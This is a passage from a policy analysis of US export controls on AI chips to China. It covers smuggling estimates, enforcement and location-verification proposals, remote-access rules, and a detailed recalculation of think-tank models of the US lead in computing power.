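All of these designs except the free-for-all depend on BIS being able to find out when a chip has gone to the wrong place, which it usually cannot do. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, retells a typical case from the news site The Information in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). A company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a shell company there with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data center and kept the chips there so that any visiting Nvidia staff would find them. Some weeks later the chips went on to China.

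A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but investigators can need years to expose one. Nvidia typically sells to firms that assemble servers, which may then pass through several layers of distributors and resellers, so it often does not know who ends up with its chips. People in the trade told the *Financial Times* that merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often sent servers to Hong Kong and then over the border to Shenzhen. Some sellers label the boxes as tea or toys. Japan was in the top tier of the diffusion rule, so the national quotas would not have limited shipments through Japan.

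American law also gives exporters little reason to ask questions. They face criminal penalties only if they break the rules willfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew what it was doing, but has reportedly been reluctant to.

### How many chips

CNAS estimates that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In 2023, the same researchers gave a 50% chance that the 2024 number would exceed 12,500.

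The newer figure comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. On one, shell companies buy fairly small batches of chips from resellers in third countries. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large volumes directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of the chips to China. The authors broke each route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the chips each one sells in a year. They gave each factor a range, ran the simulation many times with values drawn from those ranges, and weighted and combined the results.

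The ranges rest on news reports and online advertisements, and the advertisements show how rough the inputs are. On three Chinese marketplaces the authors found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips on cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for the server listings and 400 for the card listings:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

That matches CNAS's statement that the listings imply a stock of around 100,000 H100s. But only one of the three sites gave stock figures, and only for some listings. Some of the advertisements were probably fake, and two sellers may have been offering the same chips. The listings may also miss large purchases, since anyone buying thousands of chips would probably deal directly with a supplier. CNAS treats the listings mainly as evidence that a market exists.

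Another of its clues, Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, is weaker than it looks. That share implies far more chips than local companies could plausibly use, but Nvidia assigns revenue to the place where it bills the customer, and the chips may legally go elsewhere.

Documented cases account for far fewer chips than CNAS's median estimate. CNAS cites three large ones connected with China, worth $120 million, $103 million and $390 million. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the Malaysian case, they come to about 12,000 chips, even if everything in the largest case was bound for China. That is near the bottom of CNAS's range, and CNAS acknowledges that the rest is extrapolation. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes a later case, Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025 against a network that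 had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. CNAS makes a fair argument that a shortage of confirmed cases proves little when so few people are looking for them, but the shortage also means that nobody can check the estimate.

By the median estimate, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Erich Grunewald of IAPS, who helped build the model, gave *The Economist* a higher range, a tenth to a half of China's training capacity. Campaigners tend to leave out the range. *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's defense of a bill on chip tracking, mentions only the 140,000 figure. The uncertainty makes it hard to tell how badly the controls were failing, but it is a good reason to collect better data, which was CNAS's first request.

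### Staff, customer checks and rewards

CNAS urged Congress to raise BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, the amount the Trump White House had requested. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases alone. A single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and as of May 2024 the bureau reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on its staff.

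Chip companies are better placed than BIS to find out who their customers are. CNAS wanted Nvidia to investigate buyers more thoroughly before substantial sales, require its distributors to do the same, and tell BIS in confidence how it did this. CNAS also proposed a notification rule that BIS could introduce without new powers or a larger budget. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled items to a foreign location or owner would have to report it within a month, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. A smuggler could lie or split an order into batches of 99, but a false report is itself an offence, and investigators could use the database to find out which reseller had the chips last.

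CNAS modelled its proposed rewards for informants on those of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. Since 2011 the commission has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people who reported violations, each of whom receives 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. CNAS also wanted Congress to let private citizens sue violators and keep part of what they win. Both ideas need a defendant that an American authority can fine, so they would work well against a careless American server maker but much less well against a Malaysian shell company with no assets.

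CNAS (2025) argued that enforcement became more important when the administration allowed H20 sales to China, because the narrower the rules are, the more enforcing them matters. The purpose of the rules was also becoming harder to explain to companies. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology's project, described mixed signals about American aims after the H200 decision. By then, the government was licensing a chip for sale to China while its own officials accused smugglers of taking the same chip there.

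### Location verification

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove over the internet, as often as necessary, that the chip had not gone to China, whereas an inspector who visits a data center learns only where the chips are that day. IAPS developed the idea in its 2024 paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*.

Satellite positioning is precise to a few metres but unsuitable, because the signals often do not reach the inside of a data center and anyone can fake them with about $200 of equipment. IAPS preferred to measure the delay in messages:

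1. The manufacturer gives every chip its own secret key and stores it in the chip's security hardware.
2. A trusted server in a known place, which IAPS calls a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back.
4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip has just answered.
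5. The server converts the delay into a maximum distance. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

IAPS tried this with real network measurements and a server in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip with that delay can be at most 933 km from Osaka. A circle of that radius contains no part of China. It includes some of North Korea, but IAPS thought a chip there was extremely unlikely to respond that fast. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km. That circle includes Japan and much of China, so the delay doesn't establish that the chip is in a permitted country, and investigators have a reason to look into it.

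A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server, since no signal can travel through fibre faster than light does, but a slow reply shows very little. Smugglers could easily delay a chip's replies, but they have no reason to, because the chip would then fail the test.

Honest chip owners can also fail the location check, because internet traffic does not follow the shortest path. A message between Seoul and Shanghai takes about as long as one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. Putting servers close to the chips solves this.

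The accuracy of such methods ranges from about 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the calculation and the servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund promises accuracy of about 50 miles (80 km). A single server could place a chip within that distance only if the chip answered within 0.8 milliseconds, so the server would have to be in or near the same city. Checks in Malaysia need far less precision because the country is more than 1,000 km from mainland China. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a local chip was not in mainland China even if the round trip took 10 milliseconds. IAPS thought that a few dozen servers would cover the world for this purpose and would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

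A better-equipped smuggler could try radio or laser links, which are faster than fibre. They carry signals at about 300 km per millisecond, so a chip could be 50% farther away and still reply in time. IAPS proposes using the higher speed in the formula, but that makes the test less precise. The Tokyo chip's circle would grow to about 1,400 km and reach into China, so Tokyo would need its own server.

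Stealing the key is a more serious attack. Someone who extracted it could send the chip to China and leave another device in Malaysia to answer in its place, promptly and with a valid signature. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia puts the key on the chip, where removing it would take highly specialised tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel think an adversary with physical access to the chip could still steal the key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified up to 100% of chips this way.

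Nvidia also objected to built-in remote controls. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages and turned out to have security flaws. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that a location check needs only a software update, reads none of the customer's data and cannot switch a chip off. The bill the group supports includes a statement that nothing in it requires a kill switch, and it allows on-site audits of data centers with no internet connection.

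The replies are correct about the method IAPS described, and much of Nvidia's post attacks something the bill does not require. But Nvidia's concern has some basis, because IAPS's own paper discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow down a chip if its owner could not prove its location. A government that had made location checks compulsory might well ask for that next. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also warns that tracking could erode foreign buyers' trust in American technology. Beijing had already cited security when it discouraged purchases of the H20.

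Nvidia has since moved partway toward this, describing optional software in December 2025 for monitoring chips across a data center. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running* reports that the software can infer a chip's location, starting with the Blackwell generation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether checks should be mandatory. Smugglers will not opt in, so voluntary software mainly helps honest customers show that they are following the rules. CNAS wanted BIS to make regular checks a condition of importing the chips. BIS would then have a list of chips that had stopped responding, but someone would still have to find them.

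IAPS has proposed more than this one technique. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* gives policymakers several methods to choose from that could be in use within about a year.

### The case for controls on remote access

Location verification does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Malaysia. The chips are where their owner says they are and respond promptly to location checks, and renting them out was legal until November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips they used remotely in Southeast Asia.

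The policy groups were slow to ask for controls on cloud access to computing power, and some at first advised against them. CSET's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023) recommended against cutting off Chinese customers' access to cloud computing, because doing so did not appear feasible and might have harmful consequences. The diffusion rule later dealt with the problem indirectly by limiting how many chips would be available to rent in middle-tier countries. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out in May 2025 that, without the rule, no American export control would restrict renting out computing power.

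That August, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed nearly the opposite in RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025). They criticised the H20 sales for giving up leverage and argued that the United States should rent chips to China instead. A provider can cut off access to rented chips, but Nvidia can't take back chips it has sold to a Chinese company. The argument is stronger for running models than for training them, because a developer that has trained a model on rented chips can take the weights and run the model elsewhere. It also depends on where the chips are. Carnegie suspects that Chinese companies prefer to rent outside the United States because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily on US soil.

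By 2026 more of the groups' work was about how to restrict remote access. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of a bill in Congress, recommends covering the rental of raw computing power but not low-risk software services. In June a CNAS researcher argued in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that cloud companies should have to verify who was using their chips and report it to the federal government. The companies probably knew something about their largest customers already, but no law required them to find out or to tell anyone.

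Shortly after these proposals, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI got the US government's attention by releasing Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips and of using others remotely through a party in Thailand. Within days, according to Stanciuc, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips.

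It was unclear what BIS could do with such a list. Stanciuc reports doubts about whether an agency that controls the movement of goods can regulate cloud computing, while the Carnegie Endowment held that BIS already had the authority but had never used it. The two views can be reconciled. BIS can restrict whom a data center serves as a condition of letting it buy chips, but only if the sale needs a licence, and sales to Malaysia did not. Restricting the use of chips already installed is harder to justify legally.

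In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. To comply, a data center has to know who ultimately owns its customers, but a firm that can buy chips through a Malaysian shell company can also rent them through one.

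## How the case against selling chips to China was calculated

Better enforcement is worth paying for only if it matters how many chips China gets. In two reports, each published while the administration was weighing a sale, the Institute for Progress tried to quantify how much it matters. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) covered the B30A and came out on 25 October. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) covered the H200 and came out on 7 December, the day before Trump approved that chip's sale. The same four people wrote both reports, and the second reuses most of the first one's model.

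Both reports estimate how much of the AI computing power produced in 2026 would go to American companies and how much would go to China. A lead of 10 means that the United States adds ten times as much as China that year. Chips installed before 2026 do not count.

### What went into the model

The B30A report measures everything in units of the B300, Nvidia's flagship chip at the time. A chip with a fifth of its total processing performance (TPP) counts as 0.2. The lead is then:

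US lead = US companies' share of American output ÷ (Chinese output + smuggled chips + legal imports)

American output means chips that American companies design, wherever the chips are made. Adamson and colleagues estimated it from Nvidia's revenue. Analysts' forecasts implied that Nvidia would earn about $155 billion from data center chips in the fiscal year ending in January 2026. At average prices, that equals 2.31 million B300s. Adding the chips already in use at the end of 2024 gave a stock of 3.34 million. They assumed that this stock would grow 2.3 times in 2026, which requires 4.34 million new units. Nvidia uses 63% of TSMC's capacity for a packaging step that nearly all American AI chips need, so they divided the 4.34 million by 0.63 and got 6.89 million for the whole industry. They allocated 75% of that to American companies and the rest to companies in partner countries.

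The estimated US lead depends on the growth assumption. If Nvidia's stock only doubled in 2026, the industry's output would be 5.3 million and the US lead without exports or smuggling would be 24 instead of 31.

Chinese output is harder to estimate. The report cites five estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, ranging from 40,000 to 146,000 B300-equivalents, or 1% to 4% of American output. It cites only two forecasts for 2026. SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's production to fall to 62,000 because of manufacturing bottlenecks, while Bloomberg expected it to rise to 160,000. Adamson and colleagues averaged the two forecasts and added 50% for other Chinese companies, which gives 167,000, or about 2.4% of American output.

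The figure is so low because export controls also cover the machines that make chips. An estimated 5% to 20% of Huawei's AI chips work, compared with a likely 60% to 80% of Nvidia's. China also makes little high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. By the paper's calculation, China would produce enough of it in 2026 for about 275,000 of Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, equivalent to 55,000 B300s.

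The estimate of smuggling in 2026 starts from CNAS's median estimate of 140,000 chips in 2024. The calculation puts this at 4% of American output that year and applies the same share to 2026, which gives 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than all of China's own production. It uses only the median, although CNAS's range is wide. At the low end of 10,000 chips, the 2026 figure would be only about 20,000 B300-equivalents.

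Nobody knew how many B30As China would buy, so the estimates use China's past share of companies' revenue. The conservative scenario uses 26%, Nvidia's share of revenue from China before the 2022 controls. The baseline uses 45%, because several makers of chipmaking equipment got well over 40% of their revenue from China in 2024, when Chinese firms were stockpiling with government help. The aggressive scenario applies 45% to the whole American industry, including companies such as Google that generally rent out their chips instead of selling them. All three scenarios assume that Beijing or the sellers would cover the extra cost of using B30As.

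Each case then has two versions, depending on whether chip supply can grow. If it can, chips for China are made in addition to those for other buyers. If factories are already at full capacity, every chip for China is one fewer for the United States and its partners.

| Scenario for the B30A in 2026 | Chips China gets from US makers (B300-equivalents) | US lead if supply grows | US lead if supply is fixed |
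|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 276,000 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Conservative exports | 1.13 million | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Baseline exports | 1.95 million | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| Aggressive exports | 3.10 million | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

The inputs reproduce every ratio in the table. (The text of the report contains one slip. It describes the aggressive scenario with growing supply as selling China 31% of planned output, but the published ratio requires 45%.)

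The report's summary compares a lead of 31x with one of "less than 4x", which overstates what a ban on sales would achieve, because the 31x lead also requires perfect enforcement. With smuggling at the assumed rate, a ban on B30A sales would leave a lead of about 12x, and allowing them would cut it to 4x. That is still a large loss, but smuggling accounts for more than half of the fall from 31x.

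### What an H200 cluster costs

Developers train large models on thousands of linked chips, so they can still build a powerful cluster from weaker chips if they use more of them, and more of everything that goes with them. Khan and colleagues therefore asked how much more a cluster of H200s would cost than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

A server with eight B300s performs 36,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and one with eight H200s performs 16,000 trillion. Matching one B300 server thus takes 36 ÷ 16 = 2.25 H200 servers. The report then compares three costs:

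- Servers: the median rental price was $22.58 for an H200 server and $41.24 for a B300 server, so 2.25 of the older ones cost 1.23 times as much.
- Networking: the cost rises with the number of chips, so it is 2.25 times as high.
- Energy: an H200 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts and a B300 server 15.1, so the H200s use 1.52 times as much.

Data from Epoch AI on 41 clusters suggest that servers make up 71% of the total cost, networking 19% and energy 10%. Weighting the three ratios accordingly gives:

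0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45

A Chinese developer using H200s would pay about 45% more than an American developer using B300s for the same training power. The report rounds this premium up to "around 50%". The same method gives a premium of 24% for the B30A, which the first report rounds down to 20%. The rounded figures therefore overstate the difference between the H200 and the B30A.

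Inference depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. The H200 offers about as much memory speed per dollar as the B300. Nvidia advertised its Blackwell chips as 30 times better than the H200 at inference, but Khan and colleagues reduced that advantage to 1.7 times in an appendix. They divided by 2 because the comparison used a number format that developers had not yet adopted at scale, by 3.5 because it assumed poor networking for the H200, and by 2.5 because the H200 is cheaper.

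The networking step is the weakest. It relies on Nvidia equipment that linked up to 256 Hopper chips closely together, which the company no longer seems to sell. China might manage to rebuild such a system. Without it, according to industry experts consulted for the report, running a typical large model on H200s would cost 2.5 to 5 times as much. The report's range of 1 to 5 times is fair, but near parity applies only to some kinds of work.

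### Why the number format changes the answer

FP8 and FP4 are formats that store a number in 8 bits and 4 bits, respectively. The shorter format speeds up calculation and takes up less memory. The B300 can calculate in FP4, but the H200 and Huawei's chips cannot use formats shorter than 8 bits.

Nvidia designed the B300 to run three times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, rather than the usual twice. It performs about 5,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 15,000 trillion in FP4. Its TPP, which multiplies speed in trillions of operations per second by bit length, is therefore 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 in FP8 and 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 in FP4. The export rules use the higher figure, and so did the B30A report. But for a developer who trains in FP8, that figure overstates the B300's performance by 50%.

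The H200 report corrects for this by giving two estimates. In FP8, China's output is equivalent to about 250,000 B300s rather than 167,000, and the American lead without exports or smuggling falls from 31 times to 21 times.

In FP4, the lead grows. Khan and colleagues treated 70% of American output as able to use 4-bit numbers, made up of Nvidia's chips and about half of Google's. Those chips become three times as fast and the others stay the same:

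0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 1 = 2.4

Multiplying the FP8 lead by 2.4 gives about 49. The range of 21 to 49 therefore depends entirely on how far American developers adopt a new way of calculating, not on how many chips either country makes.

According to the paper, FP8 was closer than FP4 to actual practice at the end of 2025. No leading model was known to have been trained in FP4, and most developers were still using 16-bit formats. For inference, an H200 can get much of the benefit of FP4 by storing a model in FP4 and calculating in FP8. But Nvidia had published promising results for FP4 training on a small model, and the paper predicted that some companies would try it in 2026.

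### Which of the published ranges holds

The H200 report gives three ranges for the lead after unrestricted sales: 6.7 to 1.2 in the summary, then 4.0 to 1.3 and 6.7 to 2.1 in the body. The ranges look contradictory, and the body adds to the confusion by giving the wrong number format for its first range.

Recalculating from the report's inputs sorts this out. In the smallest export scenario, China spends what would have bought it 1.13 million B300-equivalents. At 1.45 times the cost, it gets 778,000. It also has 250,000 from its own factories and 276,000 smuggled Blackwell chips, while American companies get 5.17 million. In thousands, using FP8:

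5,170 ÷ (250 + 276 + 778) = 4.0

With FP4, the American total is multiplied by 2.4, and China's smuggled Blackwells count three times:

12,408 ÷ (250 + 828 + 778) = 6.7

The 4.0 figure is therefore for FP8, although the next sentence says it assumes American companies use FP4 "at scale". The same mix-up appears in a later sentence, which puts an H200 cluster's training performance per dollar in FP8 at 20% of the B300's. That is roughly the FP4 figure, since an H200 cluster that matched a B300 cluster running in FP4 would cost more than four times as much.

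| Number format | No exports or smuggling | Smuggling only | Smallest H200 sales, supply grows | Largest H200 sales, supply fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 21 | 9.8 | 4.0 | About 1.25 |
| FP4 | 49 | 11.5 | 6.7 | About 2.1 |

All the published endpoints are correct once they are placed in the right row. The difference between 1.2 and 1.3 comes from rounding. The summary's range of 6.7 to 1.2 combines the best FP4 result with the worst FP8 result, which is legitimate but makes the uncertainty about exports look larger than it is. The report also assumes up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies in each scenario, but the results are the same without a separate allowance for them.

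The table also shows that the comparison between the two chips depends on the number format. Khan and colleagues call H200 sales "moderately more favorable" to the United States than B30A sales. In FP8 with conservative exports, selling B30As would leave a lead of about 3.8 and selling H200s a lead of 4.0. The gap is this small partly because the model assumes that China would stop smuggling if it could buy Blackwells legally. In FP4 the figures are 3.4 and 6.7. Refusing the B30A and allowing the H200 was therefore a meaningful compromise only if American developers were going to move to FP4.

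### The argument for selling

Supporters of sales consider the ratio the wrong thing to measure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that sales keep Chinese engineers dependent on Nvidia. They have written years of software for its chips, and while they can still buy them, most would rather not rewrite and debug much of that software for Huawei's. In Huang's view, a cutoff would force them to switch, and the United States would then lose both the customers and the ability to threaten them with a cutoff. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China closely, describes Huang's side as arguing that tighter controls would speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power.

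A related argument, made by David Sacks, is that if Washington leaves the whole Chinese market to Huawei, the company may become good enough to compete with Nvidia in other countries. Chip companies improve by selling chips, because customers pay for the next design, find the faults and write software that attracts more customers. Adamson and colleagues present this argument before answering it, and a footnote by their successors gives it some support. Chinese authorities had already pushed DeepSeek to work with Huawei's chips, and a total American ban could lead them to direct more of those chips to expert developers, who are best able to improve Huawei's software.

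The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has long argued that revenue from China pays for research in the United States and that controls can weaken the industry they are supposed to protect. Part of ITIF's funding comes from technology companies, including some that could gain from fewer restrictions. The couple who fund the Institute for Progress have held shares in a company that favors more restrictions, so the calculations on both sides have to be judged on their merits.

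In the conservative B30A scenario, China buys about 2.3 million chips. At the expected price of $22,500, Nvidia would earn about $51 billion, a third of its projected data center chip revenue for the previous year. This would fund extra research only if the sales were in addition to those Nvidia would make anyway. If factories are full, Nvidia can sell the same capacity to an American customer, and Khan and colleagues think it would probably earn more per wafer that way. The argument that sales to China would fund more research therefore holds only if supply grows, which is also the condition under which those sales would not reduce the supply to American buyers.

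### Does a chip sold to China replace a Chinese one?

Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to Alibaba, which would otherwise have bought a similar one from Huawei. If Huawei then makes one fewer chip, China has no more computing power than it would have had without the sale, and Nvidia has taken a sale from a rival. If Huawei still makes the chip and sells it to another buyer in China, the country has one more chip. Most of the disagreement about exports is about which of these happens.

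The Institute for Progress argues that Nvidia's sales to China would add to Huawei's rather than replace them. Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet demand, so it will sell everything it makes whatever Nvidia does. Beijing can also create demand for Huawei when it needs to, by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure or telling companies to buy Chinese. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar view of supply. Even if Huawei made 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which the council called very aggressive assumptions, its total output would have 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

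At least within a single year, Nvidia's sales also cannot replace more Chinese chips than China makes. If the smallest H200 scenario replaced all Chinese production, the American lead in FP8 would be 4.9 instead of 4.0. Even on this assumption, the most favorable to Nvidia, sales on that scale would add to China's total. A sale of 100,000 H200s, equivalent to about 44,000 B300s, could in principle replace Chinese chips without adding to the total.

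Sacks and Huang are more persuasive about later years. A company that loses customers in 2026 may build fewer factories for 2029, and a model that stops at the end of 2026 cannot show the difference. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway and will pay for the factories. It adds that the United States could hold Huawei back more directly by stopping sales to China of the machines and memory Huawei needs. In particular, it wants a complete ban on deep ultraviolet immersion lithography tools, which print the fine patterns on chips. Some older versions were still legal to sell to most Chinese buyers in 2025. This is a good reply, but the ban would need the Netherlands to cooperate, since the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

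### What happened in 2026

The export scenarios were far too high. In the smallest, China buys about 1.75 million H200s in a year. Washington licensed at most a million, and by November Beijing had let only tens of thousands into the mainland, with about 600,000 more waiting in Hong Kong.

Putting those numbers into the FP8 model gives a rough idea of what the policy did to the ratio, if the other inputs are right:

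| H200s that China can use | US lead in computing power produced in 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| 100,000 | 9.1 |
| 650,000, including the Hong Kong stock | 6.3 |
| 1 million, the most Washington licensed | 5.3 |

The first 100,000 chips hardly matter. Releasing the Hong Kong stock would matter a lot, and that decision belongs to Beijing.

Khan and colleagues had expected Chinese companies to buy the H200 in significant volumes because it had no Chinese competitor and Beijing had not restricted it. Adamson and colleagues had thought that China's bans on weaker Nvidia chips would probably end soon or be narrowed. They were right that the companies wanted the chips but wrong to expect that the government would allow the purchases. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a server with eight H200s on offer in mainland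 China for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) at the end of October, three times the price a year earlier. That price implies that Huawei could not sell buyers an adequate substitute.

The same report cites The Information's account of Beijing's July plan to let companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, while giving priority to Chinese processors for inference. Beijing was trying to take American chips where Chinese ones fall short and keep the rest of the market for its own industry. If it succeeds, nearly every H200 it admits will add to China's supply of chips instead of replacing Chinese ones.

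This also weakens the argument about dependence. Washington offered China a much better chip than before, and China mostly declined it. Huang could fairly answer that Beijing had learned from three years of controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that an open market from the start would have gone differently. Nobody can test that. But dependence appeals to Washington because it gives the US leverage over China, and Beijing has the same reason to avoid it, even when the licence is more generous.

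Sales did little for American research either. H200s sold to China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue by August, according to Caixin's *英伟达H200重返中国但收入占比不足1% 预计下财年营收增长70%* (2026). The $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for the following quarter is an improvement, but still far below the $51 billion in the conservative B30A scenario. China's largest internet companies have been spending more on weaker Nvidia graphics cards that comply with the export rules. Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million of these cards, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price above $35 billion. Neither of the institute's models includes such cards.

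Smuggling may have been larger than the models assume. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. The 276,000 smuggled B300s in the institute's estimate would draw about 0.5 gigawatts, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first seems to cover several years and the second covers one. Nanos and colleagues also found at least $11 billion of suspicious server shipments in trade statistics for 2026. They considered the shipments suspicious because servers from Malaysia and Indonesia were arriving in China at $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. At $530,000 for a server with eight B300s, $11 billion would buy about 166,000 chips. That is a minimum, and it suggests that the institute's estimate was of the right order of magnitude.

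### Chinese chips and Chinese models

Chinese chipmakers' share of their domestic market passed 50%, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) attributes the shares in its title to the market research firm IDC. Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend chips were already outselling Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026)), which is hard to reconcile with IDC's figures unless Xu and IDC were counting different things.

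These shares show Nvidia losing customers, as Huang said it would. They don't measure China's computing power, because Washington and Beijing have both kept the best chips out of the market, making it smaller than it would otherwise be. IDC's unit count is more useful. IDC counted 1.016 million AI accelerators other than graphics processors going to buyers in China in the first half of 2026, most of them from Chinese companies. The institute counts an Ascend 910C as about 0.2 of a B300 and its predecessor, the 910B, as about 0.1. A full year at that pace would therefore bring about 200,000 B300-equivalents if all the chips were 910Bs, or about 400,000 if they were all 910Cs.

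That is more than the 167,000 in the institute's model, perhaps more than double. It would cut the headline lead of 31 to somewhere between 13 and 25. The comparison calls for caution because many of the chips may be weaker than a 910B, and some probably contain parts that Huawei stockpiled. Adamson and colleagues report that TSMC illicitly made 2.9 million processor dies for Huawei before the United States tightened its rules. Even the higher figure is only 6% of the American output assumed in the model. The institute seems to have underestimated Chinese production but to have been right about the imbalance.

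Huawei is also working on the software problem and aims to make Ascend chips able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). Its 2025 plans did not include a chip to match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, and according to Li's report, Nvidia still dominates the training of the most advanced models in China.

The state of AI models fits the institute's argument less well. Its reports treat computing power as the basis of America's lead in AI, so a lead of 10 or more in new chips ought to produce a clear lead in models. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Rhodium Group study from August, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure but at parity with China in AI models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is consistent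 with that rating.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers use more American computing power than the institute's ratio counts. They rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and the institute's model assigns those chips to America's partners regardless of who uses them. More computing power also lets a country serve more users, run more experiments and support more companies, which benchmark scores don't measure. Still, parity in models makes it harder to argue that a fall in the computing lead from 10 to 6 would matter much by itself.

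Chinese models also weaken the idea that selling hardware secures American influence. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) points out that Chinese models can spread by running on American chips and cloud services. A customer abroad can depend on Nvidia and still choose a Chinese model over an American one.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group published its own projections on 2 December 2026, and its ratios are much lower than most of the institute's. In the first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from large American cloud providers. The US lead peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production. In the second scenario, Washington enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. This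 doubles the lead in 2027 from 6 to 12. By 2030 the lead is 17 if Chinese production grows slowly and 5 if it grows fast.

Rhodium's 12 is compatible with the institute's 21 and 49 because they measure different things. The institute divides one year's new American chips by one year's new Chinese chips. Rhodium divides all the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including older chips and what they rent abroad. A stock built up over many years changes more slowly than a year's production. Alongside their projected 31-to-1 lead in new chips, Adamson and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States had about five times China's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025. Rhodium's measure is better for comparing what each side can do with AI at a given time, while the institute's is better for judging how much a particular sale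 would add.

The projections can also be used to test the argument about Huawei. If Huang is completely right that strict controls cause China's chip production to grow fast and continued access keeps it slow, the projected ratio for 2030 is 5 under both strict enforcement and the transactional policy. Selling access would have gained the United States nothing on this measure, and the US lead in 2027 would have been smaller. If Chinese production instead grows at the same speed under either policy, as the institute expects, the ratio is higher under strict enforcement, at 17 against 5 with slow growth or 5 against 3 with fast growth. Huang might reply that the ratio leaves out what matters most to him, since strict enforcement would end with China having a large chip industry of its own and Nvidia having lost a market.

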